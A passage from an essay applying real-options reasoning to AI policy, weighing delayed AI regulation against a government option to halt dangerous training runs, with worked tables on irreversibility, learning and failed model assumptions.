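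This is a sound use of the theory if the rule is hard to undo and waiting doesn't allow something worse that is also hard to undo. Rinehart doesn't show that AI laws are hard to repeal, and the difficulty varies a good deal. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order in a day. A statute is usually harder to remove, especially once companies have spent money complying and begun to benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

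Rinehart argues that waiting is safe because American regulators already have powers such as consumer protection and product recalls, and counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. These powers can deal with a chatbot that cheats customers, but a recall does nothing about a model still in training or weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

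For existential risks, Rinehart thinks detection matters more than prevention and that any rules should be federal. But an option to halt requires both detection and a way to act on what is found, and the government must have the authority to act before it needs to use it. His argument therefore counts against detailed rules about how companies must build AI, but it supports evaluators inside the companies and is compatible with a law that lets the government stop a dangerous training run.

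He also notes that when a regulator waits to keep its choices open, companies face more uncertainty about the rules. A standing power to halt AI would likewise make some investors hesitate even if nobody used it, and supporters of a halt option should include any worthwhile projects lost that way in the carrying cost, *c*. Clear rules about what would trigger a halt would reduce the loss.

### Which choice is harder to reverse, and which teaches more

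The arguments for delaying AI and for delaying AI laws have the same form, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer either. To choose between them, a planner has to judge which step would be harder to reverse and which choice she would learn more from.

The earlier formula assumed that she learns the truth either way. Now suppose she might learn nothing during the year, in which case she proceeds with development irrevocably if she still can. Let *a* be the chance of learning the truth if development continues and *b* the chance if it halts. With a 10% probability of danger, continuing is worth 40 + 50*a*(1 − *x*), and halting for the year is worth (1 − *h*)(40 + 50*b*). The last column of this table gives the highest *h* at which halting is still the better choice:

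| Chance of passing the point of no return, *x* | Chance of learning by continuing, *a* | Chance of learning during a halt, *b* | Halting is better if *h* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | never better |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 34% |

In the second row, a halt is the wrong choice even if restarting is guaranteed, because it yields too little information. In the last row, halting is better even with a one-in-three chance that it becomes permanent. People who disagree about pausing often argue about *h* and *x*, but the difference between *a* and *b* can matter just as much.

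The same questions help with individual laws. A rule that makes companies report dangerous test results is fairly easy to repeal and gives regulators information they wouldn't otherwise get, so option reasoning favours passing it early. A permanent ban on a whole type of research is harder to defend because it would be difficult to lift and would end some of the learning.

The next table shows what remains of the formal results when their assumptions fail. Its figures come from the invented numbers in the worked example.

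| Assumption | How it fails for AI | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The holder can hedge with a traded asset | No traded asset follows AI's value to society | Direction: being free to choose the timing is still worth something |
| More uncertainty makes the option more valuable | A risk-averse holder may value it less | Nothing |
| Losses have a known limit | People do not agree on how bad extinction would be | Break-even value: the imperfect halt is worth something only for losses between 200 and 1,200, if society can also refuse to proceed |
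| The planner knows the probability of danger | Nobody has a record of comparable systems | Break-even value: at a carrying cost of 5, the imperfect halt pays for probabilities from 7% to 20% |
| The planner knows how quickly extra wealth loses its value | Economists disagree, and the answer changes the price enormously | Break-even value: a highest acceptable risk for each assumption |
| Only continuing is irreversible | Investment and skills may not return after a halt | Break-even value: before any warning, *x* must exceed 1.8 times *h* to justify halting, if the planner is certain to learn the truth within the year either way |
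| Information arrives whatever society does | Some of it comes only from building or using AI | Nothing, until someone compares what each choice would teach |
| The outlook worsens gradually | A catastrophe may come with no decline beforehand | Nothing, unless tests or smaller accidents give a warning |
| The planner has no rivals | Rivals may cause the same catastrophe, and Tan's model of the race puts no price on waiting | Direction: a halt is worth less if rivals can continue |
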